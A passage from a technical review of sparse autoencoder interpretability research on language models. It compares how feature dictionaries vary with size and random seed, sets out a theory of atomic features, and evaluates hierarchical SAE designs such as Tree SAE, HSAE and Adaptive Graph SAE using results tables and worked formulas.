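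By this rule, 657 of the features in a dictionary of 1,536 were novel compared with a dictionary of 768. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity to its nearest counterparts was only about 0.3. On inputs where it fired, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. This fits poorly with the comparison to a microscope, because low magnification blurs things but doesn't leave them out.

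The remaining features overlapped with ones in the smaller dictionary, but not always as several children of one parent. Some features in the larger dictionary resembled several in the smaller one. To explain how this could happen, Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features can have one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two features. A dictionary of nine can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The "blue square" feature then has two parents, blue and square, which are found only in the smaller dictionary.

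One way to test whether features are atomic is to train a second SAE on the decoder directions of an existing one, instead of on the model's activations. In one experiment, the first SAE had 49,152 decoder directions, and the second had 2,304 features and used about four of them per direction. The second SAE broke the feature for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. When a language model was given descriptions of a feature's parts and had to pick that feature from five options, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

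The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so this breakdown may omit a component specific to the Einstein feature. The capital E suggests that some of the mixing is absorption, as in Chanin and colleagues' spelling experiments. Leask and colleagues attribute the combining of features to the sparsity penalty. Their GPT-2 dictionaries grew from 768 to 98,304 features, but L0 stayed between 35 and 44. The experiments therefore show that dictionaries trained this way are neither complete nor atomic, but they don't settle whether the network has atomic features that another setting would find.

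### Different random seeds

A researcher may choose a dictionary size to get coarse or fine features, but nobody has a reason to prefer one random seed, the number that determines an SAE's starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. The data and its order were the same for both SAEs, and only the seed differed.

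The same feature can have a different position in each dictionary, so Paulo and Belrose paired the features one to one, using an algorithm that maximizes the average cosine similarity. They did this separately for encoder and decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of features passed. Across nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the others. For Meta's Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features, trained with different seeds, shared 30% of their features.

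Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One feature in the first SAE responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, with a score of 0.87, so someone who had trained only that SAE would have had no reason to doubt the feature. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was 0.10.

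Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, are more optimistic. They argue that researchers should routinely measure agreement between runs, and propose the average cosine under the best one-to-one pairing $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\cos(a_i, a'_{\pi(i)})\big|$$

Here $a_i$ and $a'_j$ are decoder directions from the two runs. TopK SAEs with 16,384 features reached about 0.80 on Pythia 160M. This contradicts the 42% less than it seems to, because an average of 0.80 could mean that two thirds of the features match at 0.98 and one third at 0.45. Song and colleagues also used a smaller dictionary, ignored the encoder, and picked the training settings that gave the highest agreement.

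Their experiments with artificial data are more informative, because they could compare each run with the real features as well as with other runs. When the dictionary had 160 features for 80 real ones, it matched the real ones well, with an average cosine of 0.95, but two runs agreed with each other at only 0.77 because each used the spare features differently. Two runs can therefore disagree substantially even though each has found almost all the real features. When the dictionary had 80 features for 800 real ones, the match with the real features was 0.75 and the agreement between runs was 0.60.

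Agreement also depends on how often a feature fires. On Pythia, the rarest features had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their partners in another run, compared with 0.96 for the most common. Parents fire more often than their children, so the top of a hierarchy should be more stable than the bottom.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared individual features across 96 seeds, using TopK SAEs with 16,384 features trained on a middle layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These unstable features fired less often and responded more to word fragments and punctuation. Removing them barely harmed reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. More training reduced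 the share of unstable features at first, but it levelled off at about 8%.

One explanation is that many unstable features come from a region of activation space that each SAE divides up differently. The same pattern appeared in artificial data in which 80 features had their own directions and 20 shared a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs found similar planes. In GPT-2, this region's effective dimension is around 60% of the whole space's, so SAEs that find the same region still agree only loosely.

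Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs were more consistent than SAEs with the older penalty on total strength. Paulo and Belrose found the opposite, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. In Song's experiments, the older type had many rarely active features, which lowered its average consistency. In Gerasimov's, it was very stable but reconstructed the activations less well. Consistency can't be the only goal, since an SAE that always returned the same dictionary, whatever its training data, would be perfectly consistent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends reporting stability across seeds and presenting SAE features as "one valid approximate decomposition rather than the true features".

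### A theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues start from a postulate: every activation is exactly a sum of terms $z_i a_i$ from $M$ fixed atoms, with at most $K$ atoms active at once and no negative strengths. The directions $a_i$ form the columns of a matrix $A$. For some constant $\gamma > 0$ and every vector $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries, they also require

$$\lVert A v \rVert_2 \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert_2.$$

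Two different descriptions that each use at most $K$ atoms differ in at most $2K$ entries. Under the inequality, the weighted atoms in that difference can't cancel to zero, so the two descriptions can't produce the same activation.

Their uniqueness theorem also requires every possible set of $K$ atoms to occur together on some inputs, with strengths varied enough that the examples don't all fall into a few lower-dimensional slices. To see why, suppose someone always sees a tree and a sidewalk together from their window. They could describe both with the single word "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree elsewhere, they would need a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel the unwanted part, so the shortcut becomes less efficient when combinations vary.

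A strict hierarchy doesn't have all these combinations, because the concept "hash browns" never occurs without the concept "food". The uniqueness theorem therefore doesn't apply to strict hierarchies, the case that matters most here, and Peng and colleagues need other results for them.

The first of these, the recovery principle, concerns SAEs that are too small to hold every atom. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and number the atoms from most to least common. An SAE of size $m$ is guaranteed to recover atom $i$ if

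$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j,$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. In words, the atom must be common compared with all the atoms that don't fit. The SAE must also have the right sparsity and come within a constant factor of the best possible error, and each atom must sometimes occur without any given other one.

The guarantee is weak. If $p_i$ falls in proportion to $1/i^2$, the sum is roughly proportional to $1/m$ and the number of guaranteed atoms grows with $\sqrt{m}$, so a dictionary 100 times larger is guaranteed to recover only 10 times as many. Trained SAEs did much better in simulations. With 4,096 atoms, eight active at a time, and the correct sparsity, about 94% to 96% of features had a match in every larger dictionary, with matches judged by when the features fired.

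### Directions can change while firing patterns stay the same

For hierarchies, Peng and colleagues prove a separate theorem about families with one parent and two children, where exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. A large enough SAE with the right sparsity will have features that fire on nearly the same inputs as the parent and each child. The theorem doesn't promise the right directions, for a reason that takes one line to write down. If the child $c$ is never active without its parent $p$, then for any $\lambda \ge 0$

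$$z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\, a_p + z_c\,(a_c - \lambda a_p).$$

Suppose food has strength 1, hash browns has strength 0.5, and $\lambda = 1$. The right-hand side then has food at strength 1.5, plus 0.5 times a new direction, hash browns minus food. Only the parent's strength and the child's direction have changed. The total and the number of active features stay the same, and each feature still fires on exactly the same inputs. Both versions therefore have the same reconstruction error, so reconstruction doesn't favor either one when an SAE is trained.

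This makes geometry a poor guide to hierarchy. In the earlier example, where food and hash browns were at right angles, Park's test gave a cosine of −0.71. With $\lambda = 1$ it gives −0.89, although the network is the same and the features fire at the same times.

Firing patterns stay the same only because Peng and colleagues exclude negative values of $\lambda$. Chanin and colleagues' account of absorption uses the same identity with $\lambda = -\delta$. At $\lambda = -1$, the parent's strength becomes $z_p - z_c$, so the parent doesn't fire when the two strengths are equal. Peng and colleagues assume that the child is sometimes stronger than the parent, which would make the parent's new strength negative, and an SAE can't produce negative strengths. They also assume that the strengths vary over a range of combinations, so no single merged feature can replace both. In Chanin and colleagues'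 derivation, both strengths are always 1.

The two results are therefore compatible. Peng and colleagues have had their theorems checked by computer, so the remaining doubt is whether real networks meet the conditions. If "food" is always at least as strong as "hash browns" inside a model, the theorem does not rule out absorption.

### Persistence across sizes

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, usually so that a search engine can find related texts. They embedded about 90 million texts and trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features. They used a larger $k$ for larger SAEs, from 32 for the four smallest to 128 for the two largest.

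They first predicted that many features in a small dictionary would have counterparts in every larger one. To test this, they matched features one-to-one between each dictionary and each larger one, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For dictionaries of 4,096 features, 73% of directions persisted in Gemini and 69% in Nemotron. They also retrained some of the Gemini SAEs with a different seed, and some of the smaller SAEs for both models with $k = 128$.

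| Features in dictionary | Matched at same size, new seed (Gemini) | Matched in every larger dictionary (Gemini) | Same (Nemotron) | Same, $k = 128$ (Gemini) | Same, $k = 128$ (Nemotron) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 92% | 59% | 51% | 43% | 41% |
| 4,096 | 87% | 73% | 69% | 59% | 64% |
| 32,768 | 54% | 48% | 39% | 39% | 42% |

The often-quoted figure of about 70% comes from a dictionary size that gives a favourable result. At 32,768 features, fewer than half persisted, even though they had to match only two larger dictionaries. But the seed column shows that much of this loss has little to do with size. Changing only the seed changes nearly half the features in a dictionary of 32,768, and requiring matches in both larger dictionaries lowers the share that persists by only another six percentage points.

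Paulo and Belrose found similar agreement at the same dictionary size, 42% against 54% here, with a stricter rule and a different kind of model. The two sides disagree less about the data than about what to emphasise. They also measured different things, since Leask and colleagues asked how much a larger dictionary adds, and Peng and colleagues asked how much it keeps. Both amounts can be large at once. About 3,000 Gemini features persisted from the dictionary of 4,096, which is most of that dictionary but only about 2% of the one with 131,072.

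### Different training data

The second prediction was that SAEs trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features on five collections: the full set, the datasets built from Wikipedia, the datasets without Wikipedia, and two random groups of datasets. Between 26% and 59% of SAE directions matched across pairs of collections. For comparison, they ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. At most 15% of those directions matched, with a median of 1%.

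The comparison shows that similar data don't automatically produce similar directions. But principal components are a fairly easy baseline to beat, because they must be at right angles to each other and can rotate a great deal after a small change in the data. Also, eight of the ten pairs of collections shared at least one dataset.

In both tests, features that fired more often were more likely to match, as the recovery principle predicts. Song and colleagues saw the same thing across seeds. But almost any method would find common patterns more reliably than rare ones, so this only mildly supports the existence of atoms.

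### Known hierarchies

For the third prediction, Peng and colleagues used three hierarchies with undisputed answers: words by their first letter and first two letters, cities by continent and country, and species by biological rank from kingdom to genus. For each category, they used half the examples to choose the single feature and activation threshold that best identified it. They scored that feature on the other half with F1, which is close to 1 only if the feature fires on most members of the category and little else.

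Averaged over categories and models, the score at every level was highest at 65,536 or 131,072 features. This is good evidence that a large dictionary can contain both broad and narrow features, because the scores for letters and continents should have fallen if larger dictionaries only replaced broad features with narrow ones.

The continent and country test is weaker evidence that the two levels fire together. The SAEs couldn't reliably detect continents from city names, so Peng and colleagues embedded the questions "what continent is [city] in" to test continents and "what country is [city] in" to test countries. They never tested the parent and the child on the same text, and a feature that fires for Africa when the question is about continents may not fire when it is about countries. The prefix and species tests don't have this problem.

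### The parent that disappears and returns

Peng and colleagues also found that a lost parent returned, as predicted, for words starting with A. The table shows how often the Gemini feature that best identified these words fired on four groups of them.

| Dictionary | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 features, $k = 32$ | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 features, $k = 32$ | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
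| 131,072 features, $k = 128$ | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

With 2,048 features, the SAE had separate features for words starting with ab-, ap- and as-, and each of their directions included some of the direction for A. The general A feature rarely fired on those words. The largest dictionary still had the narrow features, but its general feature again fired on nearly every word starting with A.

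Peng and colleagues explain this with an imaginary family of three atoms, pet, cat and dog. If the dictionary has room for one feature, the best choice is a mixture, which they call a molecule, of mostly pet with a little cat and dog. It fires for both animals. If there is room for two, the best choices are the molecules pet-plus-cat and pet-plus-dog, and no feature fires for both animals. If there is room for three, each atom can have its own feature. In this account, the parent, pet, is missing only at intermediate sizes.

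But the dictionaries in the table differ in $k$ as well as in size. When Peng and colleagues retrained smaller dictionaries with $k = 128$, the dip disappeared. The dip probably comes from the same incentive as absorption, which is to represent the input with fewer active features, though here a hard limit creates it instead of a penalty. An SAE limited to 32 active features gains by merging "a" and "ab", while one allowed 128 has room for both.

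So tight sparsity was probably the main cause of the parent's disappearance, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. That weakens the parent's return as evidence for the theory of molecules, because a shortage of room in the dictionary should have caused a dip at $k = 128$ too. They retrained the dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 32,768 features but not the one with 2,048, so the check is incomplete. Still, it suggests that some of the splitting in earlier work, including Leask's, came from keeping L0 low while the dictionary grew.

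Raising $k$ helps keep parents active but can make the rest of the dictionary less repeatable. In the table of persistence, setting $k$ to 128 lowered persistence in five of six cases, which may be partly because 128 active features are too many for a dictionary of 512. Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries trained from two seeds matched less closely when more features were active, and in Gerasimov's experiments the unstable share rose from 5% at $k = 32$ to 12% at $k = 80$.

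### What a cosine of 0.7 can miss

Most of these results depend on counting two features as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. Such a match is very unlikely to happen by chance, because among 131,072 random directions in Gemini's 3,072 dimensions, the closest to any given direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.09. Matched features also tend to have similar meanings. When Song and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of paired feature descriptions from 1 to 10, pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1.

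For hierarchies, though, the threshold has a serious blind spot. Compare the earlier dictionary that had separate directions $f$ for food and $h$ for hash browns with the one in which hash browns had absorbed food and pointed along $f + h$. The cosine between the two versions of hash browns is

$$\frac{h \cdot (f+h)}{\lVert h \rVert\, \lVert f+h \rVert} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71,$$

which passes. The food directions are identical, so both features persist by this measure, even though activation coverage finds the link between them only in the first dictionary. Leask and colleagues used an even lower threshold of 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B. Two siblings that had both absorbed the same parent would have a cosine of 0.5, so they could count as the same feature.

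Peng and colleagues also matched features by the correlation between their activations, which suits this question better. At 4,096 features, 60% persisted in Gemini and 66% in Nemotron, not far below the figures for directions. In their simulations, however, directions persisted more than firing patterns did when $k$ was much too low.

Even correlation can stay high when a single link is lost. If a food feature fires equally strongly on 1,000 texts out of millions and then stops firing on the 50 about hash browns, its old and new activations still have a correlation of about 0.97.

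### Could all the SAEs share a bias?

Felsenstein proved that separate samples can agree on a wrong tree if the method has a consistent bias. SAEs could have this problem too. If a low $k$ makes an SAE mix correlated concepts, a second SAE with the same $k$ will probably mix the same ones, because the correlations are in the data. The mixtures would then persist across seeds and be mistaken for atoms.

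SAEs can also learn similar features because they started from the same weights. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it used one seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection. Earlier work matched features between Gemma Scope SAEs for neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think that success probably depended on the shared seed.

Some evidence suggests that stable features aren't just artifacts of the method. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same kind of SAE on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, so the SAE's design doesn't produce them by itself. Peng and colleagues compared two embedding models from different companies. Of the 131,072 features in each of the largest dictionaries, about 11,000 had a counterpart in the other model with an activation correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000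 had one at 0.5 or above. A quirk of one model can't explain these matches. But both SAEs had the same design and were trained on nearly the same texts, so a bias in how SAEs handle correlated concepts could still affect both.

It is also uncertain how far the results extend to the layers of a language model that generates text. An embedding is meant to capture what a whole passage is about, which may favour features for topics such as food. A language model's activations must also help predict the next token. They involve word fragments and punctuation, where Gerasimov and colleagues found many of the least stable features. Peng and colleagues suggest testing their predictions on such activations next. The results for seeds don't suggest a large difference between the two, but earlier studies of dictionary size in language models, such as Leask's, didn't raise L0 as the dictionary grew.

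### Persistent features and persistent links

The hierarchy of food, potatoes and hash browns comes from Peng and colleagues' largest Gemini dictionary. They linked a parent to a child if activation coverage was at least about 0.7 and the child was active on no more than half of the parent's activations. The coverage also had to be at least five times the parent's overall activation rate, which excludes features that fire almost everywhere, like the one Cao and colleagues found. This produced 114,762 links. The features linked under food include cheeses and sausages, but also nutritional information, which is about food but isn't a kind of food.

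All these links come from a single dictionary. Peng and colleagues tested whether features persist, but not whether the links between them do. If each feature in a chain of three had an independent 70% chance of persisting, all three would persist about a third of the time. The real figure could well be higher, because common features persist more often and related features may persist together.

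Links can also change when the features they connect stay the same. To keep the hierarchy readable, Peng and colleagues removed a direct link whenever a third feature fitted between the two. Food, for example, loses its direct link to cheddar if the dictionary has a cheese feature that fits between them. This removed about 40,000 of the 154,316 links that met the other criteria. A larger dictionary will have more of these intermediate features, so a child's direct parent may change. A fairer test would match the features of two dictionaries and check whether, for example, food is still somewhere above hash browns.

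## Does a method that requires a tree create the tree?

Peng and colleagues added their links after training, so nothing in the training pushed their features towards a hierarchy. Several newer SAE designs build in part of the hierarchy, often to prevent absorption, and their designers then report the resulting hierarchy. Doolittle and Bapteste objected to this kind of evidence in biology, because a program that can only draw trees will draw one for any data. How far the objection applies to an SAE depends on which parts of the hierarchy its designers fixed in advance.

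### Designs that impose an order but no links

The Matryoshka SAE has several dictionaries of increasing size, each containing all the features of the smaller ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, write its reconstruction loss as a sum over the sizes $m$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features alone. With sizes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720, all four reconstructions use the first 2,048 features, and only the largest uses the last 16,384.

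This works against absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary has a feature for food, only the largest has one for hash browns, and an activation is $f + h$, with the two directions at right angles. The smallest dictionary's error on this input is 2 if the food feature doesn't fire and 1 if it does. Turning the food feature off would let the largest dictionary use one fewer active feature, but it would increase the error of all three smaller ones.

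But nothing in the loss connects hash browns to food. Researchers add the links afterwards with a rule such as activation coverage, and the rule determines whether a feature can have several parents or none.

A matching-pursuit SAE picks its active features one at a time. At each step it takes the feature whose decoder direction $d$ best fits what is left of the activation, subtracts that feature's contribution, and continues with the remainder:

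$$r_{t+1} = r_t - (d \cdot r_t)\, d$$

The new remainder is at right angles to the feature just removed, which resembles Park's geometry for broad and narrow concepts. Ideally, broad features come out first and refinements later. If the activation is $3f + 2h$ and the dictionary has $f$ (food) and $h$, food comes out first, at strength 3. But if the dictionary also has a merged feature along $f + h$, that feature comes out before food because its strength is about 3.5.

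According to Cao and colleagues, earlier work found that a matching-pursuit SAE recovered an artificial hierarchy that a Matryoshka SAE could not fully reconstruct. In their own tests on GPT-2 small, the matching-pursuit SAE reconstructed best of the designs they compared, but showed more feature splitting and absorption than an ordinary TopK SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found much the same on artificial data, where matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed well by exploiting small accidental overlaps between directions, without learning the true features. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the true features best, despite reconstructing poorly.

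### Designs with built-in links

The design in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* fixes every link before training starts. Each broad feature in the top-level dictionary has a small "expert" dictionary of 16 or 64 narrower features, which runs only when the broad feature is active. The reconstruction adds two parts for each active broad feature $j$:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} \Big( z_j d_j + U_j\, \mathrm{SAE}_j(V_j x) \Big)$$

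The matrix $V_j$ compresses the activation to four or eight dimensions, the small dictionary selects one feature, and $U_j$ maps the result back to full size.

On Gemma 2 2B, this SAE learned a marriage feature with narrower features for divorce and engagement, and a question-word feature with narrower ones for "what", "where" and "who". It reconstructed activations better than a TopK SAE and showed less absorption in the spelling test. It also responded more consistently to translations. When the researchers compared the eight strongest features for an English sentence with those for its French version, an average of 8.4 out of a possible 16 differed, versus 9.8 for the TopK SAE.

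This SAE can only represent a two-level tree, so none of this shows that the model's concepts form one. Each narrow feature has exactly one parent, and its activation coverage is always 1. Whenever a broad feature is active, exactly one of its children is too, though that child may be very weak. The evidence for hierarchy therefore depends on whether the pairs make sense, and the paper supports this mainly with examples in which the narrow feature is strongly active. One example puts "Stanford" under "Bay Area", which fits Grandien and colleagues' loose definition of a parent, although Stanford isn't a kind of Bay Area.

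Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, let training choose the links. Their hierarchical SAE, or HSAE, has four dictionaries of 2,048 to 16,384 features, each of which reconstructs the whole activation by itself. Every 5,000 steps, each feature takes as its parent the most similar feature in the next smaller dictionary, except that the fifth of features with the weakest matches get no parent. A penalty then pulls each parent towards the total of its children:

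$$\Big\lVert z_p d_p - \sum_{c} z_c d_c \Big\rVert_2^2$$

Training also replaces a parent's contribution with the sum of its children's contributions 5% of the time. In one resulting tree, a general time feature splits into features for daily and longer timescales. The daily feature then splits into features for "today" and "tonight", for the word "day", and for parts of the day such as morning.

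In HSAE, children jointly replace their parent in a finer description of the same activation, much as three base64 features seemed to replace one. In the expert design, by contrast, the parent stays active and the child adds detail to it.

Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE also keeps the parent active. It has a single dictionary divided into two or four layers, and a feature can have one parent in any earlier layer, or none. A gate sets the child's strength to zero unless the parent is active:

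$$z_c^* = \begin{cases} z_c & \text{if } z_p^* > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The loss adds up the reconstruction errors after each layer, as in a Matryoshka SAE.

A Tree SAE links children to parents before the children have learned anything. The training program periodically finds dead features, which haven't fired for 10 million tokens, and assigns them as children to the parents with the most accumulated error. If one parent has an error of 12, another has an error of 5, and there are three dead features to place, the first parent gets two, an error of 6 per child, and the second gets one. Each child then learns whatever reduces the error while its parent is active, which may or may not be a special case of the parent's concept.

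| Design | How features get parents | Parents per feature | Longest chain of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE | Rule applied after training | Depends on the rule | Depends on the rule |
| Matching-pursuit SAE | Rule applied after training | Depends on the rule | Depends on the rule |
| Expert dictionaries | Fixed before training | One for every narrow feature | 2 |
| HSAE | Similarity, updated during training | One, or none for the weakest fifth | 4 |
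| Tree SAE | Assigned during training | One or none | 2 or 4 |

### False parents

A gate guarantees activation coverage, so coverage can't be used to tell whether a link makes sense. Cao and colleagues argue that coverage is a poor guide in any case. Their two main examples are the meaningless feature and the time feature with a political child, both described earlier.

The meaningless feature's direction closely matches the first principal component of the activations. The feature's frequency alone doesn't explain its perfect coverage, because a feature that fired at random on a fifth of tokens would cover only about a fifth of another feature's activations. Both examples come from Tree SAEs, where a gate can produce perfect coverage by itself. But the researchers also found a pair with unrelated meanings and 0.98 coverage in a Matryoshka SAE, which has no gates, so the problem isn't limited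 to their own design.

They therefore add a reconstruction condition. They train a linear probe to distinguish the tokens on which the child fires from all other tokens, and take the probe's direction $d_c^*$ as the true direction of the child concept. The score of a pair is

$$S(p, c) = \min\big(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\; d_c^* \cdot d_p\big).$$

The score is high only if both features point towards the child concept. In the experiments, a pair passes if both features are among the five that align best with the probe. The time feature passes for its two real children and fails for the political one.

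The condition isn't enough by itself either. For a feature that responds to "Monday", the time feature was only the third-best match to the probe. A feature for numerical prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" ranked second, presumably because of the spelling. Cao and colleagues therefore require coverage as well.

Even with both conditions, the test could reject a true parent. Suppose the dictionary represents food and hash browns as perpendicular directions $f$ and $h$. A probe that separates hash browns from all other foods needs only $h$, so the food feature would score zero. In practice the probe will probably include some of $f$, since knowing that a text is about food helps separate hash browns from everything else. The amount depends on which other foods are in the data.

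### Scores that training raises directly

Cao and colleagues also argue mathematically that their training loss raises the reconstruction score. Let $S_p$ and $S_c$ be the cosines of the parent's and child's directions with the child concept. If the two directions are nearly at right angles, the lowest loss possible for any choice of strengths is about $1 - S_p^2 - S_c^2$ for an ordinary SAE and $2 - 2S_p^2 - S_c^2$ for a two-layer Tree SAE.

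| Case | $S_p$ | $S_c$ | Ordinary loss | Tree SAE loss | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent unrelated to the child concept | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both contribute equally | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Parent takes over the child concept | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary loss is the same in all three cases, but the Tree SAE's loss penalizes unrelated parents. A high score therefore shows in part that training did what its designers intended. The Tree SAE's loss is lowest when the parent takes over the child's concept completely, a possibility the researchers acknowledge. A parent with several different children presumably can't take over all of their concepts.

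On GPT-2 small, more of the tested pairs passed in Tree SAEs than in Matryoshka, matching-pursuit or TopK SAEs. But the results were only slightly worse when the researchers ignored a Tree SAE's own links and searched the same SAE for pairs by coverage. Most of the advantage seems to come from how the features developed, and little from the explicit links.

Luo and colleagues' main measure is also close to their loss. The penalty makes a parent equal to the total of its children, and the measure checks whether the parent is active exactly when at least one child is. The mismatch was 36.1 for separately trained dictionaries with links added afterwards, 29.7 for HSAE without the penalty, and 21.3 for the full HSAE. When the researchers allowed at most two children per parent, it was 22.8. They conclude that language models naturally divide concepts in more than two ways, but a difference of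 1.5 is weak evidence for this, especially on a score that the loss pushes down.

Requiring a tree did not make the features behave like one. In Gemma 2 2B, parents were active for an average of 77% of their children's activations, compared with 66% for links added after training. In Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, the figures were 35% and 31%. HSAE still produced a tree for Qwen, but children fired without their parents about two thirds of the time, so the single-parent structure came from the method and had little support in the firing patterns.

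### Parent sets that compete

In September 2026, *When Trees Are Not Enough* introduced the Adaptive Graph SAE, which doesn't require a tree. It starts from four separately trained SAEs with 2,048 to 16,384 features each. A feature can have zero to three parents in any of the four SAEs.

The program narrows the possible parents of each feature to 12, which allows 298 different sets of one to three. For each set $P$, it compares the child's contribution with the sum of the parents' contributions, averaging over inputs on which the child is active:

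$$S(c, P) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert z_c d_c - \sum_{p \in P} z_p d_p \big\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_c d_c \rVert_2^2}$$

Suppose a feature for blue squares contributes $b + s$, while the features for blue and square contribute $0.5b$ and $0.5s$ on the same inputs. If $b$ and $s$ are perpendicular and have length 1, either parent alone scores 0.375 and the two together score 0.75. Adding an unrelated feature of strength 0.5 would lower the score to 0.625, so the program would choose only blue and square.

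To qualify, a set of parents must score higher than all its subsets, including the empty one, every other candidate set of the same size, and random and deliberately wrong parents. All its members must be active together on at least 40% of the child's activations, a looser requirement than Peng and colleagues' 70%. To exclude copies, the child must also improve the reconstruction by at least 0.03% beyond what its parents achieve. The program accepts the highest-scoring sets first and skips any that would create a loop.

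Training then continues with an extra loss based on the same rules. The program also moves any part of a child's direction that matches its parents back to the parents, which reverses absorption. In a separate test, one round of this correction reduced the absorption rate on the spelling benchmark from 42% to 28%. After each round of training and correction, the program discards the graph and infers a new one from the revised features. It repeats this cycle until the features and the graph stop changing much.

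### A test with a known answer

*When Trees Are Not Enough* tests the method on artificial activations with 24 features. Eight have no parent, eight have one and eight have two. A child can be active only when all its parents are. The researchers also planted 32 false answers, including features that were merely correlated, grandparents in place of parents, and single members of two-parent sets.

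| Design | Features recovered (of 24) | No-parent sets (of 8) | One-parent sets (of 8) | Two-parent sets (of 8) | Total (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Graph SAE | 24 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| HSAE | 23 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Tree SAE | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Ordinary SAE, no links | 24 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The Adaptive Graph SAE also rejected all 32 false answers. HSAE and Tree SAE can't represent a child with two parents, so they could have scored at most 16, but they did badly even on the sets they could represent. HSAE barely beat an SAE with no links. The Tree SAE was held back by recovering only 10 of the features, since a set counted only if the SAE had recovered the child and all its parents.

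The test suited the new method in another way. The researchers gave related features overlapping directions, and the scoring formula depends on such overlap. If food and hash browns had equal strengths and were at right angles, food would score

$$1 - \frac{\lVert h - f \rVert_2^2}{\lVert h \rVert_2^2} = 1 - 2 = -1,$$

which is worse than the 0 for having no parent. The program would reject the link even though hash browns never occurred without food. The perfect score is strong evidence that the search finds relations of the kind it was built for, but related concepts may not overlap like this in a language model.

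### The graph for Gemma 2 2B

On layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, the method produced a graph in which 65% of the 30,720 features had neither parents nor children, and another 12% had children but no parents. About 18% had one parent and 5% had two or three. Among the features with parents, 24% had more than one. That share was 25% with medical abstracts instead of general text, and 33% with a Qwen model and larger dictionaries.

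A method restricted to trees can't produce this kind of result, and the result weakens the case for a single tree that covers most features. But the 65% depends on the thresholds, and the scoring formula would miss any true parents at right angles to their children, so the figure doesn't measure how much of Gemma lacks a hierarchy.

The graph also grew during training, from 3,125 features with at least one parent to 7,091, although Gemma itself didn't change. Some of the increase could come from better features, since the dictionaries' ordinary training also continued. But the added loss rewards the relations the program searches for, so some links may exist only because of that loss.

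Only 0.3% of the links connect features within the same dictionary. About 72% run from a smaller dictionary to a larger one, and 28% run the other way. Peng and colleagues found over 100,000 links inside a single dictionary using coverage. The difference probably comes from the scoring formula. Sparsity discourages two features in the same dictionary from representing the same content at once, but each dictionary reconstructs the activation separately, so features from different dictionaries often overlap. Some of the links may connect near-copies, since the child has to add so little.

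Features with multiple parents are similarly ambiguous. One convincing example of a feature that doesn't fit in a tree is a child feature that responds to references to an appellant in a lawsuit. Its three parents respond to appeals courts, to forms of the word "appeal" (including non-legal uses), and to parties in litigation. The child was active on 484 tokens and all three parents were active together on 448, with an overlap of 442. The three together also predicted the child's contribution much better than any one or two of them did.

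But sparsity may have favoured a feature for the combination, as with Leask and colleagues' blue square. A feature with several parents can therefore be as much a product of the method as a feature with one parent.

### Interventions on features

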